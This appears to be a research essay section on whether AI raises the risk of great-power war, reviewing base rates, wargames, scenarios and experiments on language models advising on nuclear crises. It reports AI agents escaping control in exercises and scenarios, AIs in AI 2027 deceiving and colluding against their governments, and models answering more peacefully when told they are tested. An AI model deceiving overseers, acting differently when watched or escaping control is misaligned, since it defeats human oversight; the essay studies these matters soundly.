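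China's record is also evidence against diversion. Taylor Fravel, in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), counted 23 territorial disputes involving China since 1949 and found that it had offered compromises in 17, usually when its leaders faced threats at home. After the Tibetan revolt of 1959, for example, they wanted quiet borders and help from their neighbours. Taiwan is an important exception, because China has not offered to give up its claim there.

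Diversion is therefore a weak explanation for a deliberate attack on a great power. A leader who needs a quick success would do better to pick a weaker opponent, and unrest may keep the army busy at home. Domestic upheaval seems more likely to worsen an existing crisis. A government that has spent a year blaming its rival for unemployment will find it harder to accept a compromise over Taiwan. None of these studies covers job losses on the scale AGI might bring, though AGI might also produce enough wealth to compensate the people who lose them.

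### How likely is a great-power war?

A base rate depends on what one counts. A reasonable list of great-power wars since the defeat of Napoleon has nine: the Crimean War, the wars between France and Austria in 1859, Austria and Prussia in 1866 and France and Prussia in 1870, the Russo-Japanese War, the First World War, the Soviet–Japanese fighting of 1939, the Second World War, and the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other. There has been none since 1953. These figures imply very different chances for the next ten years:

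| What one counts | Record | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power wars, 1816–1953 | 9 in 138 years | 48% |
| World wars, 1816–2026 | 2 in 211 years | 9% |
| Great-power wars since 1953 | 0 in 73 years | 12% |

The top two rows assume that wars happen randomly at a constant rate. The bottom row uses Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened.

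Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) argues that war between great powers has declined for lasting reasons. Aaron Clauset's *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018) examines 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and concludes that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be statistically distinguished from a lucky run. Bear Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* (2019) also disputes the decline. But *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), by Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård, finds signs of a real change, most likely in the mid-1960s.

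The nine wars help explain why the dispute is hard to settle. If great-power wars of every size had continued at the pre-1953 rate, the chance of having none for 73 years would be under 1%. If world wars had continued at the rate of two in 130 years, the chance of having none since 1945 would be about 29%. Wars like those of the 1850s and 1860s have very probably become rarer, but the evidence is much weaker for wars on the scale of 1914 or 1939, which matter most here.

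A long peace may also have depended on conditions that AI could change. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) say that no Cold War proxy conflict escalated to great-power war, though their count must leave out Korea. They credit careful management, which sometimes barely succeeded and relied on direct communication and on leaders having hours to decide. They fear that AI will shorten that time, and there are now more small wars to manage. In 2024, 61 conflicts involving at least one state were active, the most since records began in 1946.

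Experts' estimates vary as much as the base rates. In late 2024 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asked 357 strategists and forecasters whether there would be another world war by 2035, meaning a conflict on several fronts among great powers. *Welcome to 2035* (2025) reported that 40% of respondents expected one. This does not mean that they put the probability of war at 40%, and they were not a random sample of experts.

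For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts on nuclear issues and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, how likely it was that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. A great-power war could happen without such a catastrophe, so its probability could be higher than these figures.

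Neither headline figure isolates AI's contribution to the risk. Burdette and Demelash call the risk of preventive war over AGI low but give no number, and Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate the risk of great-power war. A survey could ask the same people how likely war would be by 2035 if AI progressed quickly, and how likely if it stalled. Answers of 12% and 8% would suggest respondents thought fast AI progress raised the risk by half, though they might also expect it to come with other changes, such as worse relations between Washington and Beijing. Ten years of peace would provide almost no evidence about which figure was more accurate.

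## Exercises with human players and written scenarios

In a policy exercise, experts respond to an invented crisis instead of estimating how likely a war is, as they would in a survey. The organisers write a scenario, give each player a role and release information in stages, called turns. In each turn the players debate and decide what to do, then learn what happened next from a script or a facilitator's ruling. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, describes this as arguably more realistic than a survey because decisions have consequences within the game. It finds much of the value in how and why players make their decisions, which is why the discussion afterwards matters.

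Exercises are good at exposing gaps in planning. Players may ask for a hotline that nobody has set up, or find that an order they gave in the first hour has ruled out an option they need in the second. But exercises can't show how likely a crisis is, because the designers choose the crisis. They also give little evidence of how often people would respond in a particular way. If four groups out of four ordered an attack, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar groups that would do so would run from about 40% to 100%. According to War on the Rocks, wargames normally have few runs and many uncontrolled variables because resources are limited, but this would be unacceptable in other sciences. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) used AI players instead, though a game without people can't show directly what people would do.

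Governments run exercises of this kind too. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME (*The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*) that officials from several departments began planning for AGI in 2022. They met in the White House Situation Room and played the American and Chinese sides of an AI race. The details are classified and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended, so the public evidence comes from think tanks and universities.

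### A cyberattack with no known author

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulated AI crises. In one called Robot Insurgency, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) asked players to act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of senior officials that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The researchers held four two-hour sessions over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

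Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the last session. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. In the third session, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The exercise shows how informed people reason about such a crisis, but only some of the players had experience of making these decisions.

In the first turn, players learned that a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. An intelligence assessment described similar attacks around the world, but nobody told the players who was responsible.

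Their advice depended on whom they suspected:

- If China had done it, they considered it an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they might need a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If an AI agent had acted on its own, they needed China's help quickly, to lock down networks before the agent spread.

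Players thought the United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing to cooperate closely on computer security. Their most urgent need therefore became attribution, or working out who is responsible for an attack. They also wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

In the second turn, a week later, players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. Nobody knew the agents' goals, and the agents did not communicate. Players in all four sessions said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital, and that a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance, would help. They also looked for ways to attack the agents, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.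 One group realised that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so even contacting other governments might be difficult.

The most worrying part is that players had to choose a policy towards China a week before they had the evidence they needed. A president who mobilised against China in the first week would have to ask for its help in the second.

The exercise has important limits. The published report describes which responses players favoured under each theory but does not give the number who backed each response, so it does not show that any group would have attacked China. Nobody played the Chinese government. The scenario was also probably too easy in one respect, because the designers gave players a definite answer after one week. In a real crisis, investigators might still be arguing after months, and each government might distrust the other's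 evidence.

### From an AI incident to a war

Robot Insurgency stopped well short of a war, but the players' reasoning suggests how a government could blame a rival for an AI incident and respond with force:

1. An AI system does serious damage that no government ordered. The OpenAI model that hacked Australian government servers, which The Straits Times discussed in September 2026, is a mild real example.
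2. The victim suspects its main rival. The agents may run on a Chinese model or from a server in China, but anyone can download an openly released model, and an agent can hijack a server abroad. Damage inside China might not clear Beijing either, because a suspicious analyst could explain it as a cover story or an operation that went wrong.
3. Fear of another attack cuts the investigation short. Players in Robot Insurgency said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.
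4. The victim takes military precautions. The players wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis, which in practice could mean sending ships and aircraft to the western Pacific.
5. The rival reacts to those precautions. China may be suffering from the same agents when it sees American forces approaching. It may conclude that the United States launched the cyberattack, and put its own forces on alert. American analysts could then take the alert as a sign of guilt.
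6. Someone uses force, either by striking the supposed source of the attack or in a clash between forces that are now close together. A Chinese denial would do little to prevent this, since a guilty government would deny it too.

The evidence in the second step can be weaker than it looks. Suppose analysts think there is a 50% chance that China ordered the attack, and then discover that the agents run on a Chinese model. They would expect to find this in 80% of attacks ordered by China and 40% of other attacks. The discovery should raise their estimate only to 67%, so retaliating against China would still carry a one-in-three chance of hitting the wrong country.

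Any of these steps might not happen, and the last is the least certain. Governments have put up with many cyberattacks without bombing anyone. But those attacks did not kill dozens of people in one city, and an attack that looked like preparation for an invasion of Taiwan would be much harder to ignore.

Players also identified several "no-regret" measures that governments could take without knowing who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences around critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These would limit the damage from further attacks, and so reduce the pressure to retaliate before the investigation had finished. Some require preparation, however. Players doubted that the US government could shut down vulnerable systems selectively, because private companies own most of them and the government did not know which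 were most at risk.

### How beliefs about AGI change the advice

In another RAND exercise, Two Moonshots, the players knew which country they were dealing with but disagreed about what AGI would do. Predd and colleagues ran it six times. In the first turn, US intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for direct government support.

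Players disagreed about how much of an advantage the first country to reach AGI would gain, and also about what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or acting against China's programme. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. How players defined AGI also affected how much time they thought they had. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a response so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures.

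People with the same briefing therefore gave opposing advice, and those most convinced that time was short wanted to skip the procedures in which others might correct them. The company's claim to have reached AGI needs checking, because a firm that wants government money has a reason to make it. Players did want the government to be able to judge such claims quickly and work out whether any advantage would last.

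### Intelligence Rising

All the players in RAND's exercises are on the American side, whereas Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Britain and the United States began developing in 2018, has opposing teams. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

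Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. A turn represents two years. Each team picks up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research, without knowing what the others have picked. It can keep either choice secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, considering each team's military, cyber and diplomatic strength and often rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which includes AGI.

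In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from winning. In one typical example, China and the Chinese company Tencent launched a cyber operation against the research of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Other games led to open military conflict, and in a few, someone used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories, mainly because of competition for computing power. This slowed American companies considerably, but the facilitators did not find that Taiwan usually decided the game.

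Building up cyber power seemed to destabilise the games more than building up military power. The facilitators suggest this could be because teams built up their armed forces in public and their cyber forces in secret. That explanation would fit the bargaining theory of war, in which hidden strength makes it harder for states to reach a deal.

Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare, and usually at least one team with significant AI research cheated on them. The facilitator asked each team privately whether it wanted to comply or cheat, and cheating was easier if the teams had put little effort into verification. Last-minute negotiations also tended to fail. The best results came when the teams recognised the problem early, built trust over several years and then agreed on a treaty with strict verification.

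The facilitators came to think that such a treaty must also guarantee each state's independence after transformative AI arrives. Otherwise, a state about to lose the race may see its rival's success as a threat to its existence, and attack. Such a guarantee would address the motive for preventive war, but it faces the commitment problem, since Western countries would need some way to hold a victorious China to its promise. They suggest building restrictions into the AI itself and monitoring its development, which would require rivals to cooperate on their most sensitive security projects.

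No team ever delayed deploying transformative AI because of safety concerns, even though facilitators offered that choice in almost every game and many players worked on AI risk. This is limited evidence of what people would do in reality. Teams could win by reaching the technology or accumulating power, and they often deployed it on the final turn, when they had no later round in which to benefit from waiting. People will also take risks in a game that they would not take if their families' lives were at stake.

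There are other reasons to be cautious about the findings. The three facilitators who supplied the observations had also helped design the game, made the rulings and co-written the paper, and they completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge the resulting biases. Eight games were held entirely online. Of the rest, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. The paper reports that China usually behaved more predictably and responsibly than the United States, but this is mainly evidence of how these players imagined China and a poor basis for predicting what its leaders would do.

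A Paris session that TIME observed shows how much can depend on the moderator. The 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, with the game set in 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

That ruling is plausible, because if China could no longer buy advanced chips, it would have more to gain from seizing the factories and less to lose if a war destroyed them. But it was the moderator who judged that the risk had increased, and the Chinese team had not chosen to invade. The real dispute over chips is a better test of whether an embargo increases that risk.

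The Paris game ended in 2027, after one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and killed everyone. TIME points out that the rules incorporate the organisers' view that very powerful AI is coming soon and is likely to be dangerous. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, wanted players to come away with "a more visceral sense" of how quickly things could go wrong. The game may be very good at that, but because it was designed to convey urgency, it is weak evidence that the urgency is justified.

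### Written scenarios

In a written scenario, the writers decide what every government does, with no opposing players to make unexpected moves. Scenarios are therefore mainly useful for showing how one assumption leads to another. In "Cold War 2", one of RAND's eight AGI futures, the standoff depends on many actors developing AGI. If one country kept AGI to itself, that particular standoff would not arise, though its rivals might have more reason to attack before it finished developing the technology.

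*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a much more detailed story about a race between a leading American company and its Chinese rival. China steals one of the American company's models, and the United States responds with cyberattacks. Chinese leaders consider using force against Taiwan, and American leaders consider striking Chinese data centres. The story has two endings, depending on whether the Americans slow down after finding evidence that their AI is deceiving them.

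Neither ending includes a great-power war. If the Americans keep racing, the two countries' AI systems arrange a peace that serves the AIs, which later kill almost everyone. If the Americans slow down and build an AI they can control, it negotiates a settlement with China's AI, which secretly betrays its own government. In both endings, peace depends on very advanced AIs being able to make and enforce a bargain that human governments could not. If AIs could not do this, the same theft, cyberattacks and plans for air strikes could easily lead to war. The first ending also illustrates that avoiding a great-power war would not be enough to make the outcome good.

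## Experiments on crisis decisions by language models and people

*Computer says, "war"?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could push a crisis towards war without anyone planning it. A government might use AI to predict an adversary's next move or recommend a response, while people make the final decision. Or an automated defence might respond to something like a cyberattack by itself, and the response might amount to starting a war. Companies already sell AI that could give such advice. In November 2024, Anthropic joined with Amazon and the data analysis firm Palantir to offer its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies.

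Keeping a person in charge helps less if that person follows the computer's output without questioning it enough, a tendency called automation bias. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and did not pass the warning up. An officer with more faith in the system, or less time, might have reported an attack. In the spring 2026 case of the Chinese ship, people passed on an AI error.

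In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with almost no experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A minister who has had one short briefing on AI would probably rely on it too much.

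### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more warheads and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

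A turn worked like this:

1. Each model assessed the situation, including how honest its opponent had been.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do (its signal) and privately chose an action, which could be different.
4. Both actions took effect at once, so neither model could wait to see what the other did.
5. Any action at the nuclear level carried a 5–15% chance of an accident, which raised it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

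The models chose from 30 actions, described in words. The actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population, with diplomatic protest, conventional war and tactical nuclear strikes on military targets in between.

| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, with deadline | Games in which it reached the level of a tactical strike | Games in which it reached the level of a threat to cities | All-out nuclear war |
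|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, by accident |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and strategic nuclear threats in 76%. The 95% figure includes every action at or above the level of a tactical strike, two of which are only threats, so actual nuclear use probably occurred in somewhat fewer games.

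GPT-5.2 reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but won three-quarters of its games when there was one. In one game, the side holding more territory after 15 turns would win a whole mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", and won with a tactical strike.

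Eight of the 30 actions involved giving ground, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or about 7% of the time. For a side whose troops had advanced, this was a kind of withdrawal, so Payne's statement that no model ever chose to withdraw is slightly too strong. Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. After a nuclear-level action, the other side reduced its level of force only a quarter of the time.

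The models also handled accidents badly. After the tournament's 46 accidents, no model told its opponent that the escalation had been unintended, even though the models were prompted to consider doing so. Opponents took the accidents as deliberate aggression. Governments could make the same mistake after an incident that no one ordered.

### Did the rules produce the escalation?

The scoring gave the models a strong reason to escalate. Whichever side took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. A concession would lose territory unless the opponent conceded more. Destroyed cities did not count against the winner. A threat to attack cities also counted fully only after one side had used nuclear weapons, so the rules rewarded nuclear use. The models did not see the numerical values assigned to the actions, but they saw the result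 of each turn and could learn from it. The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence that models dislike compromise.

Some prompts pushed in the same direction. In the alliance scenario, models read that backing down would make allies defect. In the first-strike scenario, they read that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini made its one deliberate all-out attack on the fourth turn of that scenario, so the attack may show obedience to the prompt more than a general readiness to destroy cities.

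The effect of deadlines is also hard to interpret. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, some of them about national survival. The mining game suggests that the deadline itself mattered, since only minerals were at stake. But a strike on the last turn of a game is safer than a real strike, because the other side cannot retaliate. Human teams in Intelligence Rising also took their biggest gamble, deploying transformative AI, on the final turn.

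Accidents could only make actions more violent. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on an online forum, points out that accidents caused two of the three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other. The critique also notes that even the most aggressive model chose a tactical strike or something more severe on at most 11% of its turns. This is compatible with Payne's 95%, which counts a whole game if either side took such an action even once.

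But all three models played by the same rules, so the rules cannot explain why the models behaved so differently. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond saying that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude threatened cities in nine of its 14 games but never attacked them. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training on human ratings, which reward harmless-sounding answers, and that this training sets a high threshold for violence without ruling it out.

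Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that training data is one reason models escalate. Classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data, and strategists have written little about how to accept defeat when the alternative is nuclear war. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

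### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), avoids many of these problems by asking for a single decision with no score to win. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about escalation in a crisis, arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences about a threat to national survival. Eight models answered each version five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

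In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Each of the eight models recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, at 1.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model.

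These figures look far milder than Payne's partly because of repetition. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of games would include at least one strike. Even a model that almost always advises restraint could be dangerous over a long crisis if someone acted on every answer.

The models also gave inconsistent advice when the researchers asked the same question again:

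| Model | Same answer all five times | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not imply restraint. Behaviour in one area also did not reliably predict behaviour in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused arms control more often than five of the others.

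The models' choices depended heavily on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because some countries really do threaten early nuclear use. Still, an adviser that bases its advice on a country's past threats could help prolong a dangerous policy.

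The multiple-choice format made some models look more hostile to arms control than they were, because it only let them choose between cooperating and refusing. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers and proposed cooperation with conditions every time. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether 8% or 23% is high.

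### How wording changes the answer

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts varied the chance of success, public support, casualties and cost. The average answer was 20.7. When the prompt began by telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

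The extra sentence also changed which factors most influenced the answers. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models in the ordinary version, but civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 when the sentence was added. This was mainly because success and public support mattered less. The effect of civilian casualties did not clearly increase across the models generally.

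This is a problem for any government that tests a model before using it as an adviser, since the model may look more peaceful in the test than in use. The result does not prove that the models were hiding anything, because the added sentence mentions human values and a model could take it as a request to give those values more weight.

Other changes to a prompt also have large effects. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game about Greenland in which a prompt about coercion made all eight models escalate more. Mistral Large 3 escalated in 21% of rounds, up from 5%. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), increasing the number of powers in a game raised the rate of war by 5 percentage points for GPT-5 and 30 for Claude Sonnet. Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often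 when they reason in Japanese than in English.

### Comparing models with people

Experiments with earlier models had already made researchers worry about this kind of advice. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put several models in charge of invented countries. Most escalated, often suddenly and without a predictable pattern. Some got into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

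That result would mean more if people behaved differently in the same position. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China without nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. Payne summarises the study as finding models significantly more aggressive than people, but how aggressive they were depended on the model and on whether the researchers simulated a discussion among the players or simply asked what the team would do.

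The simulated players also failed to reflect differences in the real players' backgrounds and preferences. A government that asked a model to play a particular foreign leader might therefore get the decisions of a generic strategist instead of ones that reflect that leader.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), a more recent comparison, found that both models and people chose more severe actions in the second round of a crisis than in the first, so escalation over time is not unique to models. No one has yet had a large group of people play Payne's game under the same rules. That experiment would show how much of the nuclear use comes from the models and how much from the game.

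### Automatic nuclear threats

A government might deliberately automate its nuclear forces to make a threat more believable. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation. If the system detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. An aggressor could instead use a fully automatic system to protect its invasion of a neighbour, by announcing that a computer would launch nuclear weapons if anyone intervened.

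Strategists compare such a threat to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then knows that only they can prevent a crash. A leader might hesitate to start a nuclear war that would destroy their own country, while a computer would follow its program.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this idea on the British public and Members of Parliament. An early version appeared as *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against its troops. Some participants read that Vladimir Putin would make the final decision on whether to launch, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically.

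Among 800 members of the public, the automatic threat raised the estimated chance of a Russian nuclear attack by 12 percentage points and the share who strongly opposed defying Russia from 11% to 20%. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, used weaker wording and left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports a similar effect on belief in the threat, just over 13 points.

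The 117 Members of Parliament were nine points more likely to favour backing down when the threat was automatic, but on average they did not find the automatic threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about an unfamiliar system that no one could bargain with. Each politician read both versions, which makes a small sample more informative but may have made the purpose of the experiment easier to guess.

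Participants in the experiment read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, so it skips the hardest step for a real government, which is proving that it has automated its forces. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that software is hard to demonstrate before a crisis. If a state gave up control to software but could not prove this to its rivals, it would run the full risk of an accidental launch and gain little extra influence.

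That risk could be severe. If a system had launched on warning in 1983, Petrov would have had no chance to doubt the report. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped to wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction of a city could not be reversed. AI Frontiers notes that a rival might also manipulate the data that an automated launch system received, and that the system would have no past nuclear exchanges to learn from.

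Most nuclear powers say they will keep people in control, and the United States and China have a joint understanding to do so. Jensen and colleagues include Russia among seven nuclear states that have said this in some form, but Schwartz and Horowitz say Russia has made no such public commitment.

### From playing a game to advising a leader

A model that uses nuclear weapons in a game could start a war as a government's adviser only if it gave similar advice in a real crisis and people followed it. Payne's games and the benchmark test the model's choices, while research on automation bias examines people's trust. None of these experiments gave senior officials a model's advice and measured what they did with it.

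If a model gives inconsistent answers, an official can keep asking until it recommends what they already want to do. For example, if a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time in a given crisis, an official who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one answer in favour. The official could then present that answer to the president as independent analysis.

A model could also mislead leaders about what a rival will do. The models in Payne's games usually predicted their opponents fairly well but failed when an opponent's behavior changed. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve and predicted at most a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. Human analysts make this mistake too, but a leader who had seen many accurate forecasts from a machine might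 be especially slow to doubt a wrong one.

Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested, so the differences between GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini in that study are a poor guide to which company's model would be safest today. Sensitivity to wording has persisted, appearing in both the 2024 experiments and the newer models Chupilkin tested. A model advising a government would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change its answers. The government would have to test the exact system it planned to use, repeatedly and without telling the system it was being tested.

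### Could AI advice prevent a war?

Good advice could correct some of the human errors that lead to war. In the first-strike scenario, Claude at first refused to act on the warning of an imminent attack, because the intelligence had significant gaps and a strike could start the war it was meant to prevent. In another turn, it recognised that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack. Many leaders in a crisis would benefit from an adviser that could raise such doubts at any hour and had no career to protect.

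AI might also make early warning more accurate by processing information more efficiently, an argument Schwartz and Horowitz attribute to optimists about automation. They add that this would help less against a rival with a small arsenal, because there would be less data to process. Whether it makes war less likely also depends on how people respond. Suppose a warning system produces ten false alarms in a decade, and officers have a 1% chance of believing each one. If AI cuts the false alarms to one, but officers trust the new system so much that they have a 20% chance of believing that alarm, the risk that they believe a false alarm roughly doubles. If that chance rises only to 5%, the risk roughly halves. Training officers to keep doubting a system that is nearly always right may be as important as improving the system.

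The forum critique of Payne's study suggests a treaty under which a third party's AI system could question or veto a decision to escalate but could never start or recommend an attack. Such a system could not cause a war by giving aggressive advice. But if the system could also veto retaliation, a rival might think it could attack safely, and probably no nuclear power would accept that. A system that could only request a delay or a second look at the evidence would be easier to accept, and automation bias might even make leaders more willing to listen to it.

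## What recent wars and the chip dispute show

### AI in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours they had struck more than 1,000 targets and killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals to classify targets, recommend weapons and draft strike plans in near real time, according to UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude was part of the system.

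A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If a proper check took an analyst four hours, checking them all would take 500 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so they could have checked many fixed sites in the weeks before. But new targets appear once the fighting starts, and someone has to check those at the pace of the strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the people who review targets have very little time and that mistakes will follow.

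This speed did not win the war. Strikes hit 13,000 targets within a month, and in July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz. Weisiger doubted that even AGI could easily defeat another advanced military, and here AI did not conclusively defeat a much weaker one. That should discourage any government that hopes for a quick war over Taiwan. But leaders elsewhere may be more struck by Khamenei's death on the first day. If they respond by letting more people order a nuclear launch, they will be taking the kind of precaution that worries Goldstein and Salib.

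### The school in Minab

The sites hit on the first day included the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and other counts reach about 180. In March, an unnamed US official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. In May, Cooper said the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

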